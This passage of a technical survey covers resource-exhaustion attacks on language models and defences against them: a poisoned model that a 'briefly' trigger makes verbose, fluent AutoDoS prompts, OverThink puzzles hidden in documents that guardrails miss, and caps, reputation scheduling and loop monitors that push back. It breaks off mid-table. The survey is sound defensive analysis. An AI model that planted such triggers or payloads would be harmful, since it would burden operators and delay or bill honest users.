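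In another version, the trigger was a request for brevity. The models had learned to write short summaries when asked to summarise "tersely", and the attacker taught them to write long ones when asked to summarise "briefly". The effect spread to similar words such as "succinctly", so honest users could trigger the attack without knowing. Unpoisoned models also wrote noticeably longer summaries for these synonyms, because their training had tied brevity to one word, but the poisoned models' summaries were much longer still.

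The paper also proposes a defence, which comes close to adversarial training against length. The defender has the finished model and 300 clean examples, but not the data that trained it. A search looks for a phrase $z$ that maximises

$$J(z) = \Delta L(z) - \lambda \, S(z)$$

where $\Delta L(z)$ is the number of extra tokens the phrase causes and $S(z)$ measures how far it shifts the model's internal state in the same direction as an open request for a long summary. Without the second term, the search mostly finds words like "detailed" and "exhaustive", which lengthen replies from any model. With it, those words drop down the ranking, and phrases that lengthen the reply for no visible reason rise.

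If the best phrase adds more tokens than a set threshold, the defender treats the model as poisoned. The defender then inserts the phrase into the clean examples, leaves their replies at the proper length, and briefly trains the model on them. The method flagged at least eight of every ten poisoned models in each test. It also flagged 13 of 80 clean ones, which is a high rate, but a false alarm leads to an unnecessary round of training rather than a refused customer. Without the second term, the search flagged at least seven of every ten clean models.

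The extra training worked well for the neutral trigger phrases. With the trigger present, replies fell to between 100% and 114% of the model's normal short length, even though the defender had sometimes recovered only part of the phrase. Li and colleagues report that the search usually found the "briefly" trigger too, but they give no reply lengths after retraining for it. Honest users are more likely to set off this trigger than the neutral ones.

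The full procedure for a three-token trigger would take roughly 30 to 87 hours on one high-end graphics processor, depending on the model, and longer triggers take more time. That is a reasonable amount of computing time for a model that many people will use. Suitable examples may be harder to get. Summarisation datasets can supply a short and a long version of the same answer, so the defender knows what length to expect. In open conversation, a good answer to the same question might have 20 words or 500, so the defender would first have to decide how long each reply should be.

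## The case for limiting the work a request can cause

Resistance trained into a model disappears if someone alters the weights. An output cap still works, because the software that runs the model enforces it. The software counts the tokens in each reply as the model generates them and ends the reply at the cap, even if the model would have continued.

Advocates of limits point out that a limit works without judging the message. A screen has to tell attacks from honest requests, so an attacker benefits from making an attack look honest. Disguise doesn't help against an output cap of 600 tokens, because a garbled Engorgio string, a fluent AutoDoS assignment and a model poisoned never to stop can each produce at most 600 tokens. Gu and colleagues add that the two defences make mistakes for different reasons. An attacker can raise a screen's error rate by searching for messages that it misses.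 A cap makes mistakes by cutting short replies to honest requests, and how often this happens depends on where the operator sets the cap.

### From a cut-off to a work budget

When Shumailov and colleagues introduced their sponge examples, they also suggested limiting the time or energy an input can use. Before deploying a model, developers would measure how much natural inputs need and then set a threshold. The system would abandon any input that reached it.

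They did not test this, but their measurements show that its effect would depend heavily on the threshold. One translation model took 0.056 seconds on a graphics processor for a natural input and 2.414 seconds, about 43 times as long, for a sponge example made with full access to the model. A cut-off at three times the natural average would have saved 93% of the time spent on the attack. The same cut-off would have made almost no difference when sponge examples were transferred to three other translation models, where they took only 1.6 to 3.3 times as long as natural inputs. An attacker can always stay under the threshold, but the threshold still limits how much time each request can waste.

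Shumailov and colleagues thought a cut-off would protect a device's battery. For systems that must respond in real time, such as a self-driving car's vision system, they also recommended enough capacity for the worst case and, if necessary, a fallback, because abandoning an input leaves the car without an answer. A chat service can tolerate a cut-off better, since a user can often make some use of half a reply.

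Gu and colleagues broadened the cut-off into a *work budget*, a limit on how many items may enter a stage that needs more computation as items are added. The items can be tokens, candidate objects in a photograph or vehicles that a tracker is following.

A limit has to come before the expensive step to reduce the work in that step. An object detector proposes many overlapping boxes, then compares them to remove duplicates. In the object-detector experiment that also tested an image cleaner, lowering the maximum number of reported objects from 300 to 10 reduced the count under attack to between 6 and 8. But the software applied that maximum after comparing the boxes, so the result doesn't show that the comparison took less work. TrackShield, a defence for object trackers, limits the objects before the tracker compares them. Its limits alone cut tracking time under attack from 139.9 to 12.6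 milliseconds.

An output cap avoids this problem because the model performs one decoding step for each token, so the work ends when generation stops. However, Gu and colleagues found no measurement for language-model services comparable to TrackShield's, so the case for output caps is based more on arithmetic than on experiments.

### What an output cap bounds

Suppose a message has $P$ input tokens and would draw a reply of $N$ tokens if nothing intervened. With an output cap of $L$ tokens, the work is roughly

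$$W = aP + b\min(N, L) \le aP + bL$$

where $a$ is the average cost of reading a token and $b$ the average cost of generating one. The cap limits the second term for every possible message. It does nothing about the first, because the server has to read the whole input before it can generate a reply. If generating a token costs five times as much as reading one, a 100,000-token document costs as much to read as 20,000 tokens cost to write. An operator with a 600-token output cap would still bear all of that, and so needs a limit on input size as well.

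As with Engorgio and LoopLLM, the output amplification factor can't exceed $L/N_0$, the output cap divided by the length of an honest reply. If an honest reply is 200 tokens, a cap of 4,096 allows a factor of about 20, and a cap of 600 allows 3. A better search for attack prompts can't raise either limit. Gu and colleagues therefore treat the amplification factor of an attack that reaches the cap as a property of the deployment rather than the attack.

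Operators often care more about delay than about tokens. Gu and colleagues give a formula for a system that works through its stages in sequence:

$$A_{\text{total}} = 1 + f(A - 1)$$

Here $f$ is the fraction of the normal response time spent in the attacked stage, $A$ is the factor by which the attack slows that stage, and $A_{\text{total}}$ is the factor by which it slows the whole response. Suppose a server normally takes 1 second to read a message and 4 seconds to generate 200 tokens, so $f = 0.8$. With a cap of 4,096 output tokens, the worst case is about 83 seconds, or 16.6 times the normal 5 seconds. With a cap of 600 tokens, it is 13 seconds, or 2.6 times the normal time.

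The operator can also calculate the cap from the longest acceptable wait. If that is 15 seconds and the model takes one second to read the message, it has 14 seconds to generate text. At 50 tokens a second, that gives a cap of 700 tokens. This assumes that the server keeps its normal speed, but it may slow down when many attack requests arrive together.

### Setting the cap from honest replies

A common way to choose a cap is to record the lengths of replies to benign requests and take a high percentile. TrackShield, for example, sets its limits at the 99th percentile of the counts in normal video. A cap at that percentile cuts off about 1% of replies to benign requests if future traffic resembles the sample.

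For the Azure conversation trace, that cap would be 694 tokens, about 17 times the median of 41. When a few legitimate replies are far longer than the rest, a cap high enough not to cut them off also lets an attacker make other replies much longer than usual.

Translations are easier to cap because their lengths vary less. *NMTSloth* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) examined sentence pairs from United Nations documents, including 9.6 million from Chinese to Russian. The table shows how different caps would affect those Russian translations, assuming the caps and the paper measure length in the same units.

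| Output cap | Honest translations cut short | Largest factor against the median of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | about half | 1 |
| 90 | about 10% | 2.1 |
| 180 | none in this collection | 4.3 |
| 512 | none in this collection | 12.2 |

Chen and colleagues concluded that small caps are impractical, because a cap of 42 would leave at least half the translations unfinished. That argument is good against 42 but weak against 180, which would have cut no translations short and limited an attacker to about a third of the output that 512 allows. But the documents had been split into short fragments, and a user who pastes in a whole paragraph would need a higher cap.

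An operator could instead tie the cap to the length of the input. For the same language pair, the median translation was 2.25 times as long as its source, and nine in ten were at most 5 times as long. A cap of five times the input length would truncate about 10% of the translations, as a fixed cap of 90 tokens does, but it would limit the output for a ten-token sentence to 50 tokens. The most extreme translation was 13.75 times as long as its source, so the rule would need exceptions. It would also work poorly for conversation, because a six-word question may need a 600-word answer.

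Logged reply lengths can be a misleading basis for setting a cap. If replies were already capped at 600 tokens when the logs were recorded, the logs can't be used to estimate how many users wanted longer ones. Attacks in the logs also raise the percentile. If 2% of the recorded replies came from attacks and ran to 4,096 tokens, the 99th percentile is 4,096, and a cap set there would not shorten those attacks. Estimating very high percentiles also takes a lot of data, since only about one reply in 1,000 is longer than the 99.9th percentile.

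### Defaults that leave room for attack

Chen and colleagues also checked the output limits developers had set on 1,455 public translation models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and found that 1,370 had limits of 500 to 600 tokens. The median translation length in their five language pairs ranged from 24 to 42 tokens, so a limit of 512 allows outputs 12 to 21 times as long as the median.

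Developers seem to choose such limits to stop a model that would otherwise never finish, and almost no translation of an ordinary input comes near them. The German–English translator that took 20.4 seconds after the attack added a single letter was one of the models with a limit of 512 tokens. If that translation ran to the limit and each token took the same time, a cap of 180 tokens would have ended it after about 7 seconds.

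Hugging Face's software also let developers limit generation time, but none of the configuration files set such a limit. Chen and colleagues attribute this to differences in hardware, since a limit that suits a fast processor would cut off legitimate requests on a slow one.

LLMEffiChecker, the later extension of Chen and colleagues' work, repeated the survey on 20,826 text-generation models. Of these, 14,266 had a configured maximum length, ranging from 8 to 16,896 tokens, and again none had a time limit. When a developer set no maximum, the software defaulted to 20 tokens. This default prevented long outputs, but for some types of model it included the prompt, so a prompt of more than 20 tokens left no room for a reply. Operators therefore need to know whether a limit includes the prompt as well as how high it is.

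These surveys describe each model's default settings. Operators can override those settings, so the figures don't show how many running services were exposed.

### The limits an operator can set

A commercial provider sets a ceiling on each model's output. GPT models' replies to the AutoDoS attack, for example, stopped at a ceiling of 16,384 tokens. A company that builds an application on the model can usually set a lower cap for each request. The company's own server has to enforce that cap, because an attacker who can edit the setting will raise it.

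Reasoning models need a limit on reasoning tokens too. In the OverThink test where GPT-5 produced 3,610 reasoning tokens, a budget of 1,500 would have held the inflation factor to 2.7 instead of 6.4. If the system makes the model answer once the budget runs out, the user gets a reply, though perhaps a worse one. If a single cap of 3,000 tokens covered both reasoning and answer, the same attack could use all of it on reasoning, and the user would be billed for 3,000 tokens without getting an answer.

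Several methods described as reasoning budgets ask the model to be brief but don't enforce a limit. Gu and colleagues describe TALE, which estimates how many tokens a question needs and writes that figure into the prompt, and Concise CoT, which tells the model to reason briefly. Concise CoT shortened responses by about 48% with little loss of accuracy outside mathematics. But the model can exceed the figure or ignore the instruction, and a hostile user may be able to remove either. Li and colleagues even planted triggers that made the word "briefly" cause longer replies.

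CoT-Valve adjusts the model's weights instead, so it doesn't depend on the prompt. It shortened the average reasoning on a set of school mathematics problems from 741 to 225 tokens and reduced accuracy by less than 0.2%. But an average over ordinary problems doesn't establish a maximum length under attack. Conformal Thinking stops the reasoning when a statistical test suggests that more would not help, but its guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. Gu and colleagues conclude that only a hard stop in the software that runs the model guarantees a maximum.

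Time limits are also hard stops, but unlike an output cap, they allow fewer tokens when the server is slower. A limit of 12 seconds allows 600 tokens at 50 tokens a second and 240 at 20 a second. If an attack slows the server down, the limit will therefore cut short more replies to legitimate users.

An operator that limits the work each request can cause also needs to limit how many requests a user can send. A user who sends ten requests a minute makes 14,400 in a day. If each response is 4,096 tokens long, the total is about 59 million tokens, which would cost $590 at an assumed price of $10 per million. Capping each response at 600 tokens reduces the worst case to 8.6 million tokens and $86. The operator could instead set a spending limit of $50 a day, which keeps the bill down with or without the cap. But if the spending limit covers the whole application, an attacker who uses up the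 $50 shuts out everyone else until the next day.

A software agent can make many calls to a model while carrying out one task. An agent that makes 50 calls of 4,096 output tokens each generates 204,800 tokens, even if no single call exceeds its cap. The operator therefore needs a limit for the whole task, in either tokens or actions.

OWASP's 2025 guidance on unbounded consumption covers most of these controls. It recommends:

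- a maximum input size;
- rate limits and quotas for each user;
- timeouts and throttling for expensive operations;
- limits on queued actions and on total actions.

It also advises operators to manage resources so that no single user or request takes too much, and to design services that still partly work under heavy load. Its 15 measures do not include an explicit cap on output tokens, which is the most direct limit on decoding work. A timeout serves a similar purpose, but how much output it allows depends on the speed of the server.

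Unbounded consumption rose from tenth to sixth in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a security vendor's summary, describes the revised entry as centred on cost asymmetry and the resources that reasoning models use. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls the 2026 edition the first to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of incident data. The higher ranking doesn't show how often anyone has carried out an output-length attack.

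### Proving that a model will stop

A cap guarantees that generation ends, but the reply may be incomplete. A stronger guarantee would be a proof that the model always reaches its end-of-sequence token in time. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Knowing When to Stop*, attempted this for models that turn images into text. They stated the requirement as

$$\ell(x) \le K \quad \text{for every } x \in S$$

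where $\ell(x)$ is the length of the output for input $x$, $K$ is the permitted length, and $S$ is a set of inputs. For example, $S$ might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most $\delta$ at each pixel. Finding one input with a longer output disproves the claim. Trying a million inputs and finding none does not prove it, because the next one might succeed.

Wang and colleagues therefore translated the whole problem into constraints for a mixed-integer solver, a program that searches for the best solution when some variables must be whole numbers. The constraints described the permitted images, the calculations in each layer of the network, and the rule for choosing each token. The solver then looked for the input most likely to keep the model going:

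$$\max_{x \in S}\; \min_{1 \le t \le K} \left[\max_{z \ne \text{eos}} o_t[z] - o_t[\text{eos}]\right]$$

Here $o_t[z]$ is the model's score for token $z$ at step $t$, and eos is the end-of-sequence token. The bracket is the highest score among ordinary tokens minus the end-of-sequence token's score, and the minimum is the smallest such difference across the steps. If the result is negative even for the attacker's best input, then for every input in the set the end-of-sequence token has the highest score at some step, and the output stops within the limit. If the result is positive, the attacker's best input produces an output that exceeds the limit.

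The proofs worked on a very small model that lists the one to three handwritten digits in an image. For small changes to the pixels, the solver could prove that no permitted image would produce a list longer than the correct one. For larger changes, it often reached its 30-minute limit per image without an answer. Larger changes also allowed attacks, such as an altered picture of the digits 6 and 1 that the model read as 6, 1, 1.

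Wang and colleagues attacked two larger models but did not verify them. Their attack on Show-and-Tell, which captions photographs, produced a caption of more than 20 words for only one of 500 images, and that caption had 25. This suggests that the model is hard to attack, but a stronger search might find more cases. The other model, a German-to-English translator, was far less robust. Random word substitutions in one six-token sentence produced a translation of 312 tokens.

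Present-day dialogue models are much harder to verify. The proofs assume that the software always picks the highest-scoring token, but chat services often pick at random in proportion to the model's probabilities. The same message can then get replies of different lengths, and a proof would have to bound the probability of a long one. The method also needs a yes-or-no variable for every token in the vocabulary at every step. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 600 steps, that is 60 million variables, not counting those for the network's layers.

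## The case for watching generation and rationing the server

Operators can monitor each request as it runs, even if they can't prove in advance that every reply will be short. Advocates of monitoring argue that attacks are easier to recognise at this stage. An AutoDoS message reads like a long assignment, and the trigger for a poisoned model can be a harmless-looking phrase, but both keep the server busy far longer than usual.

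Monitoring also lets a service set different limits for different users. A fixed output cap treats someone who has sent a hundred ordinary requests the same as someone whose last five requests all produced replies of the maximum length. A service that keeps records can give the first user a higher cap.

Rationing protects the people waiting in the queue. Suppose a server handles one request at a time at 50 tokens a second, and two attackers each submit five messages that each trigger a 4,096-token reply. If the server takes requests in order of arrival, an honest user who arrives next waits nearly 14 minutes. If it takes one request from each user in turn, at most two attack replies come first, and the wait is under 3 minutes. The server does the same total work, but the attackers bear most of the delay.

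### How PD³F scores each user

*PD³F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines monitoring and rationing, using ideas from time-sharing operating systems, which let many people use one computer. It records each request's processing time, peak memory use, peak graphics processor use, input length and output length, then compares these in two ways with the average for past honest requests.

The first comparison, the consumption index, measures how much the request used:

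$$I_c = \frac{\sqrt{T^2 + G^2 + L_{\text{out}}^2}}{\sqrt{\bar{T}^2 + \bar{G}^2 + \bar{L}_{\text{out}}^2}}$$

Here $T$ is the time, $G$ is the peak processor use, $L_{\text{out}}$ is the number of output tokens, and the bars mark averages over honest requests. Suppose an honest request averages 10 seconds, 90% processor use and 200 tokens, while an attack takes 100 seconds, 95% and 4,096 tokens. The index is about 19, and output length alone would give about 20. The formula adds seconds, percentages and tokens without putting them on a common scale, so in practice the index mostly measures length.

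The second comparison, the tendency index, measures how closely the proportions of a request's time, memory, input length and output length match the average for honest requests. This helps with long documents, which use a lot of memory and time but have far more input than output. Zhang and colleagues found two clusters of honest requests and allowed for both.

PD³F sets a normal range for each index from the quartiles of honest requests, then adjusts the user's reputation score by a fixed step $\gamma$:

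- If both indices are normal, the score rises by $\gamma / I_c$, so cheap requests earn more.
- If only one is normal, the score falls by $\gamma$.
- If both are abnormal, the score falls by $\gamma I_c$. The attack in the example would lose 19 steps at once.
- If the user has waited a long time without service, the score slowly recovers, but only up to its starting value.

Users with the highest scores go first in each round. A score that passes a ceiling drops back to just below the starting value, so nobody can build up unlimited credit.

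The score also sets a personal limit on output length:

$$L_u = L_{\min} + \frac{S_u}{S_0}\,(L_{\max} - L_{\min})$$

where $S_u$ is the user's score, $S_0$ is the starting score, $L_{\max}$ is the maximum for the whole system and $L_{\min}$ is twice the average honest reply. With an honest average of 200 tokens and a maximum of 4,096, a user at the starting score has a limit of 4,096 tokens. At half that score the limit is 2,248, and at zero it is 400.

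PD³F makes the end-of-sequence token more likely instead of cutting a reply off at the personal limit. It raises the probability further if the reply has been repeating itself. In tests on Llama 8B with a limit of 1,000 tokens, attack replies that would otherwise have reached 4,096 tokens ended at around 1,000. They ended with a normal end-of-sequence token, but the answers may still have been incomplete.

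### What PD³F achieved

The tests covered six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Ten honest users sent five requests each while two other users attacked, and the server handled one request at a time. The attacks were AutoDoS, GCG-DoS and the data-poisoning attack by Gao and colleagues. All three predate PD³F, so the tests don't show how well the defence works against an attacker who knows its design.

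PD³F's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, averaged 0.97 for AutoDoS and 0.99 for the other two attacks. Under AutoDoS, its benign throughput was up to nearly 500% higher than with first-come, first-served scheduling, and about 200% higher than when users took turns.

Both parts of the system contributed. On Llama 70B under AutoDoS, replacing the reputation queue with simple turn-taking cut benign throughput from 0.26 to 0.09 requests a minute. Turning off the end-of-sequence adjustment increased the time to process all requests from about 5 hours to 19.

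The detection scores are less impressive than they look, because the legitimate requests were easy to recognise. They came from benchmarks of school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and short programs, and the replies to them printed in the paper are 201 to 506 tokens long. A length threshold might have separated these requests from the attacks almost as well as the detector did. Zhang and colleagues say that a legitimate request for a long text might fall in a region of their chart where no test request fell.

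The paper also doesn't report the usual false positive rate, which would be the share of honest requests that PD³F flagged. Its "false prediction rate", at most 6.6%, is the share of alarms that were false. Some of the printed scores are also inconsistent. For AutoDoS on Qwen 7B, the share of attacks caught and the share of alarms that were correct are both 1.00, so the F1 score should be 1.00, but it is printed as 0.95.

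PD³F's effect on a service that nobody is attacking is harder to judge. The table shows honest requests completed per minute.

| Model | First-come, first-served | Taking turns | PD³F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 7.27 | 9.59 | 8.54 |
| Llama 70B | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.80 | 6.14 | 6.45 |
| Qwen 7B | 5.64 | 5.84 | 6.22 |
| Qwen 14B | 3.45 | 3.74 | 4.16 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

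Zhang and colleagues call the three methods comparable, but on Llama 70B, PD³F took 132 minutes to finish the same 50 requests that first-come, first-served finished in 79. Some of the variation in the table must be noise. When a server handles one request at a time, the order of the requests shouldn't change the total time, yet the first two methods differ by 32% on Llama 8B. But they differ little on Llama 70B, which makes PD³F's result there harder to dismiss as chance.

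The defence's effect on accuracy is also uncertain. On 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 62% to 72% for Llama 8B but fell by four points for Mistral 7B and Qwen 7B. Llama's score on school mathematics rose from 72% to 90%, although there is no obvious reason why this defence would improve arithmetic. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, all three models lost four or five points.

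### When one attacker has many accounts

PD³F calculates its indices from the total time and final length of a reply, which are known only after the server has finished generating the reply. The penalty can therefore affect only the user's later requests.

The paper doesn't test an attacker who opens a new account for each message, but its formulas suggest that this would work. A new account's starting score sets its personal limit at the system maximum, so its first reply can run to 4,096 tokens. The queue would also offer less protection, because it takes turns between accounts. If the two attackers in the earlier example had 20 accounts between them, an honest user could have to wait behind 20 attack replies, or about 27 minutes.

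An operator could give new accounts a lower starting score, but honest newcomers would then face longer waits and lower output limits. If a company sends all its customers' messages through one account, a single hostile customer could damage the reputation of all the others.

*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) measured how Sybil attacks, in which an attacker uses many false identities, affect quotas for an image-recognition service. In this service, a small model on the user's device answers when its confidence is high and otherwise sends the image to a larger cloud model. Slight changes to the pixels lowered the small model's confidence and raised the share of images sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%. As with output-length inflation, the attacker sends the same number of requests, but each one takes more work.

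The defence gives each account a quota. An account can save up five cloud requests and gains another 0.69 every second, so over $W$ seconds, $n$ accounts can make at most

$$n\,(5 + 0.69W)$$

cloud requests. One account can make 46 in a minute, while 250 accounts can make about 11,600. The cloud server can process only about 2,190 in that time.

In the experiment, 25 attackers first sent one cloud request a second each, which exceeded their quotas. They then spread the same total of 25 requests a second across 250 accounts, so each account averaged one cloud request every ten seconds, well below its quota.

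The service reserved half of the 64 places in its queue for authenticated users and always served them first. During the 250-account attack, 0.1% of their cloud requests took longer than 100 milliseconds, compared with 90.5% for honest users who weren't authenticated.

The service could also place one shared limit on all unauthenticated users, however many accounts they had. In their survey of latency attacks, Gu and colleagues report that with this limit, 99% of honest cloud requests finished within 85 milliseconds, down from about 1.7 seconds. But the service also rejected 52.1% of honest unauthenticated cloud requests, up from 2.8%.

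A limit that can't distinguish honest users from attackers should reject about half the requests in this case. Honest unauthenticated users sent about 6 cloud requests a second and the attackers sent 25, while the limit allowed about 15 in total. Users whose requests were over the limit received the small model's answer instead, which lowered estimated accuracy across all honest users from 89.7% to 85.5%.

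These results come from a simulated queue with measured processing times, and they apply only partly to dialogue. The cloud model takes about 27 milliseconds per image, so limiting the number of requests also limits the work. Chat replies vary far more in length, so a chat service would need to ration tokens as well. The experiment also assumed that attackers couldn't become authenticated users, but many chat services accept anyone who signs up or pays.

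### Stopping a loop in progress

Monitoring can save work on the current request only if it acts before the reply is finished. The detector in *Breaking the Loop* works during generation, looking for repetition in the model's internal activity. For each token, it records which neurons are active and finds the earlier token with the most similar pattern. In normal replies, the best match agreed on about 85% of neurons. In loops, it agreed on more than 95%, even when the text changed slightly each time. For example, one model kept explaining how to create a database table under different names.

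The detector starts after 400 tokens. In ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations, 78% of replies are no longer than that. From then on, a small neural network examines the matches after each new token and stops the reply if it finds a loop. Stopping at 400 tokens would save four-fifths of a 2,000-token reply.

An automated search produced 2,388 inputs that caused loops in eight models. The detector was tested on the six open models with both looping inputs and honest prompts. It had an accuracy of 95.2%, an F1 score of 0.87 and a false positive rate of 2.6%. If that rate applies to honest replies that pass 400 tokens, the detector would cut short about 0.6% of all honest replies. These would all be longer than average, so the false positives would affect users who need detailed answers.

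The search that produced the attacks rewarded long, repetitive replies and did not account for the detector. The detector also requires access to the model's internal activity, so a company that rents a model through an ordinary commercial interface couldn't use it.

### Separating useful reflection from excess

Reasoning models often go back over their work for good reasons, so a monitor that stopped every reconsideration would make their answers worse. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, therefore designed a monitor called RADAR to distinguish four kinds of reply:

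- **Direct answering** reaches an answer without going back.
- **Effective reflection** includes one to five rounds of checking or correction that help to solve the problem.
- **Excessive reflection** continues past five rounds after the model already has a usable answer, and adds little.
- **Persistent looping** repeats nearly the same text until the reply reaches its maximum length.

RADAR reads the model's *attention*, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. One measurement tracks how attention divides between the prompt and the reply. The other takes the words that appear in both and checks whether attention is spread over them in the same way on each side:

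$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_v \left|q_P(v) - q_G(v)\right|$$

Here $q_P(v)$ is the share of the prompt's attention that goes to word $v$, and $q_G(v)$ is the corresponding share for the generated text. If two words split the attention equally in the prompt but 90 to 10 in the reply, $C$ is 0.6. On one DeepSeek model, $C$ averaged 0.81 for direct answers, 0.71 for effective reflection, 0.39 for loops and 0.12 for excessive reflection.

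A simple classifier combines these measurements with the number of tokens generated so far. It first checks the text at 256 tokens, then again each time the text doubles in length. Across five open reasoning models, it correctly identified the type of reply 89.8% of the time. Among the honest questions, it did worst on econometrics, where its accuracy was 48% to 68%.

RADAR can often raise an alarm before the repetition begins. The table gives the average token position at which the estimated probability of excessive reflection or looping passed each of two thresholds, counting only successful attacks. Recur is an attack that pushes a model to keep reconsidering, and the missing-premise attack uses a question that lacks the information needed to answer it.

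| Attack | Passes 50% | Passes 90% | Repetition begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recur | 75 | 1,911 | 994 |
| LoopLLM | 997 | 2,461 | 2,141 |
| Missing premise | 450 | 1,599 | 4,447 |

A higher threshold generally makes RADAR more accurate but slower to respond. Its average accuracy in separating harmful from harmless replies was 75.4% at a threshold of 10% and 88.4% at 90%. But at 90%, the alarm came after the repetition had begun in two of the three attacks.

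After an alarm, RADAR lets the reply continue but shifts the model's attention towards the pattern of normal replies until the reasoning ends. This reduced the average loop rate from 37.0% to 27.2%. It worked best against LoopLLM, where the rate fell from 34.4% to 12.8%, and had much less effect on missing-premise questions, where the rate fell from 60.8% to 52.8%. None of the attacks adapted to RADAR, so the results don't show how it would perform against someone trying to evade it.

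Honest answers did not seem to get worse. Average accuracy rose from 67.5% to 71.5%, and only one model's score fell, by 0.8 percentage points. All the models' scores are multiples of 0.8, which suggests a test of 125 questions, so the drop is probably a single answer.

Simpler methods reduced looping more than RADAR did. On an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, where 56% of attacks caused a loop, banning repeated three-token sequences eliminated loops. But it also lowered accuracy on honest questions from 66.4% to 58.4%, since good answers often repeat short phrases. RADAR left the loop rate at 40.0% and accuracy at 65.6%. AUSteer, an existing method that adjusts the model's internal activity, did slightly better, with 37.3% and 66.4%. Zhang and colleagues argue that RADAR has the advantage of identifying what has gone wrong.

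That diagnosis is sometimes debatable. RADAR classified every Recur attempt on the model GLM-4.7-Flash as excessive reflection, although none caused a loop. In one attempt, the prompt asked why a bag of sweets weighed 1,937 grams. The model correctly calculated 2,600 grams early on, then kept looking for an explanation of the wrong figure before stopping by itself after 2,583 tokens. An honest user who had added up the weights incorrectly might ask the same question.

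## Can attack requests be told apart from honest ones?

An operator who can recognise an attack can refuse it without affecting other requests, but otherwise has to limit every request. Jain and colleagues recommend paraphrasing only suspicious messages, which also requires recognising them. So far, the difficulty seems to depend mostly on the attack. Garbled requests are usually easy to recognise, fluent ones are harder, and a request that triggers a poisoned model can look completely ordinary.

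### Eleven out of twelve, or none

In *PD³F*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several existing detection methods on Llama 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 7B. They used the same three attacks they had used to test PD³F itself: fluent AutoDoS assignments, garbled GCG-DoS prompts, and requests to a model poisoned by Gao and colleagues' method. AutoDoS was designed to evade existing defences, but the team did not adapt any of the attacks to the methods they compared.

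Two of the methods perturb the request slightly or rewrite it. The other two use a language model to check the request or the reply for signs of an attack. Each cell gives the share of attacks detected on Llama, Mistral and Qwen, in that order.

| Method | AutoDoS | GCG-DoS | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturb the request | 0%, 40%, 50% | 100%, 80%, 100% | 0%, 20%, 0% |
| Rewrite the request | 0%, 20%, 80% | 100%, 0%, 100% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
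| Judge the request | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Judge the reply | 20%, 0%, 50% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

On Llama, rewriting detected every garbled prompt and none of the fluent ones, which fits the argument for it. But it detected none of the garbled GCG-DoS prompts on Mistral, and 80% of the fluent AutoDoS prompts on Qwen. The paper reports only that these two methods used a score from 0 to 100, with 80 as the threshold for an attack, so it is hard to know what went wrong on Mistral.

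The model that judged requests did much better. It caught every AutoDoS prompt, which is good evidence that screening can detect at least some fluent attacks. It missed every request to the poisoned model, where the fault is in the weights. The model that judged replies caught every reply to those requests but missed most AutoDoS replies, perhaps because they were long, relevant answers to long assignments.

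Each existing method has a clear weakness on its own, as Zhang and colleagues conclude, but the two judges together would have caught every attack in the table. The operator would still pay for much of the output, because the second judge needs a reply to check.

These percentages are all multiples of 5, so each probably comes from 20 or fewer prompts. Even if a method caught 20 out of 20, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 86%.

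Both judges also scored 98% to 100% on honest requests, which appears to mean that they let nearly all of them through. But those requests came from the same benchmarks as in PD³F's own tests, and none asked for a long answer in many parts, so the judges may have learned only to distinguish long assignments from short questions.

One request in the paper asks for the design of a financial-services system and lists at least five things to cover. The model's 506-token reply began by repeating the request word for word. Zhang and colleagues classify this example as a long input with a normal-length output. They don't say whether the request was honest, and it could be either a failed AutoDoS prompt or a genuine consultant's brief.

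### Perplexity can be too low

Zhang and colleagues also measured the average perplexity of each kind of request.

| Request | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 14.6 | 15.6 | 11.6 |
| GCG-DoS | 5,104 | 843 | 17,212 |
| Poisoned model | 249 | 287 | 197 |
| AutoDoS | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

The paper contradicts itself about whether perplexity can detect these attacks. Its text says that the very high scores for GCG-DoS and the poisoned model make perplexity ineffective, but its summary table marks perplexity as effective against both. The numbers support the table, because on all three models a threshold of 100 would separate the average honest request from the average request in either attack.

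That would cover the poisoned-model requests that the judge missed, and would do so before the model generated a reply. It wouldn't work against every poisoned model, because Gao and colleagues also planted triggers made of innocuous words.

AutoDoS prompts, by contrast, were *more* predictable than honest requests, so a filter that rejects only high-perplexity prompts would let them through. A filter that also rejects prompts with perplexity below a lower threshold, such as 6, might catch this version of the attack. This is an inference from the averages, since Zhang and colleagues did not test a two-sided filter.

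Such a filter could also flag plenty of honest text, since contract boilerplate, famous quotations and text written by another language model are all easy to predict. Long passages also tend to score lower than short ones, because the scoring model has more context for each new word. The financial-services request had 5,330 tokens, while two ordinary questions printed alongside it had 73 and 277. If AutoDoS scores low partly because it is long, an honest user who pastes in a report may score low too.

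### Puzzles that guardrails let through

In an OverThink attack, the user is honest and the hostile text is a puzzle planted in a document. Refusing the request would harm the user, so the defence has to find the puzzle and remove it.

Kumar and colleagues tested the attack against Lakera, GA Guard and Llama Guard, three guardrail programs that check text for jailbreaks or injected instructions. None of them flagged it. These programs look for signs such as forbidden content and strange strings, and the mathematical puzzle used in the attack contains neither. Kumar and colleagues expect a detector that looks for puzzles unrelated to the rest of the document to do better, but they did not test one.

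They also tried two ways of changing the document: having GPT-4o keep only the material relevant to the user's question, and having a model paraphrase the whole document. They tested both forms of the attack: the general passage and the puzzle tied to the page. "On topic" measures how far the answers were free of any mention of the puzzle.

| Defence | Attack | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy | On topic |
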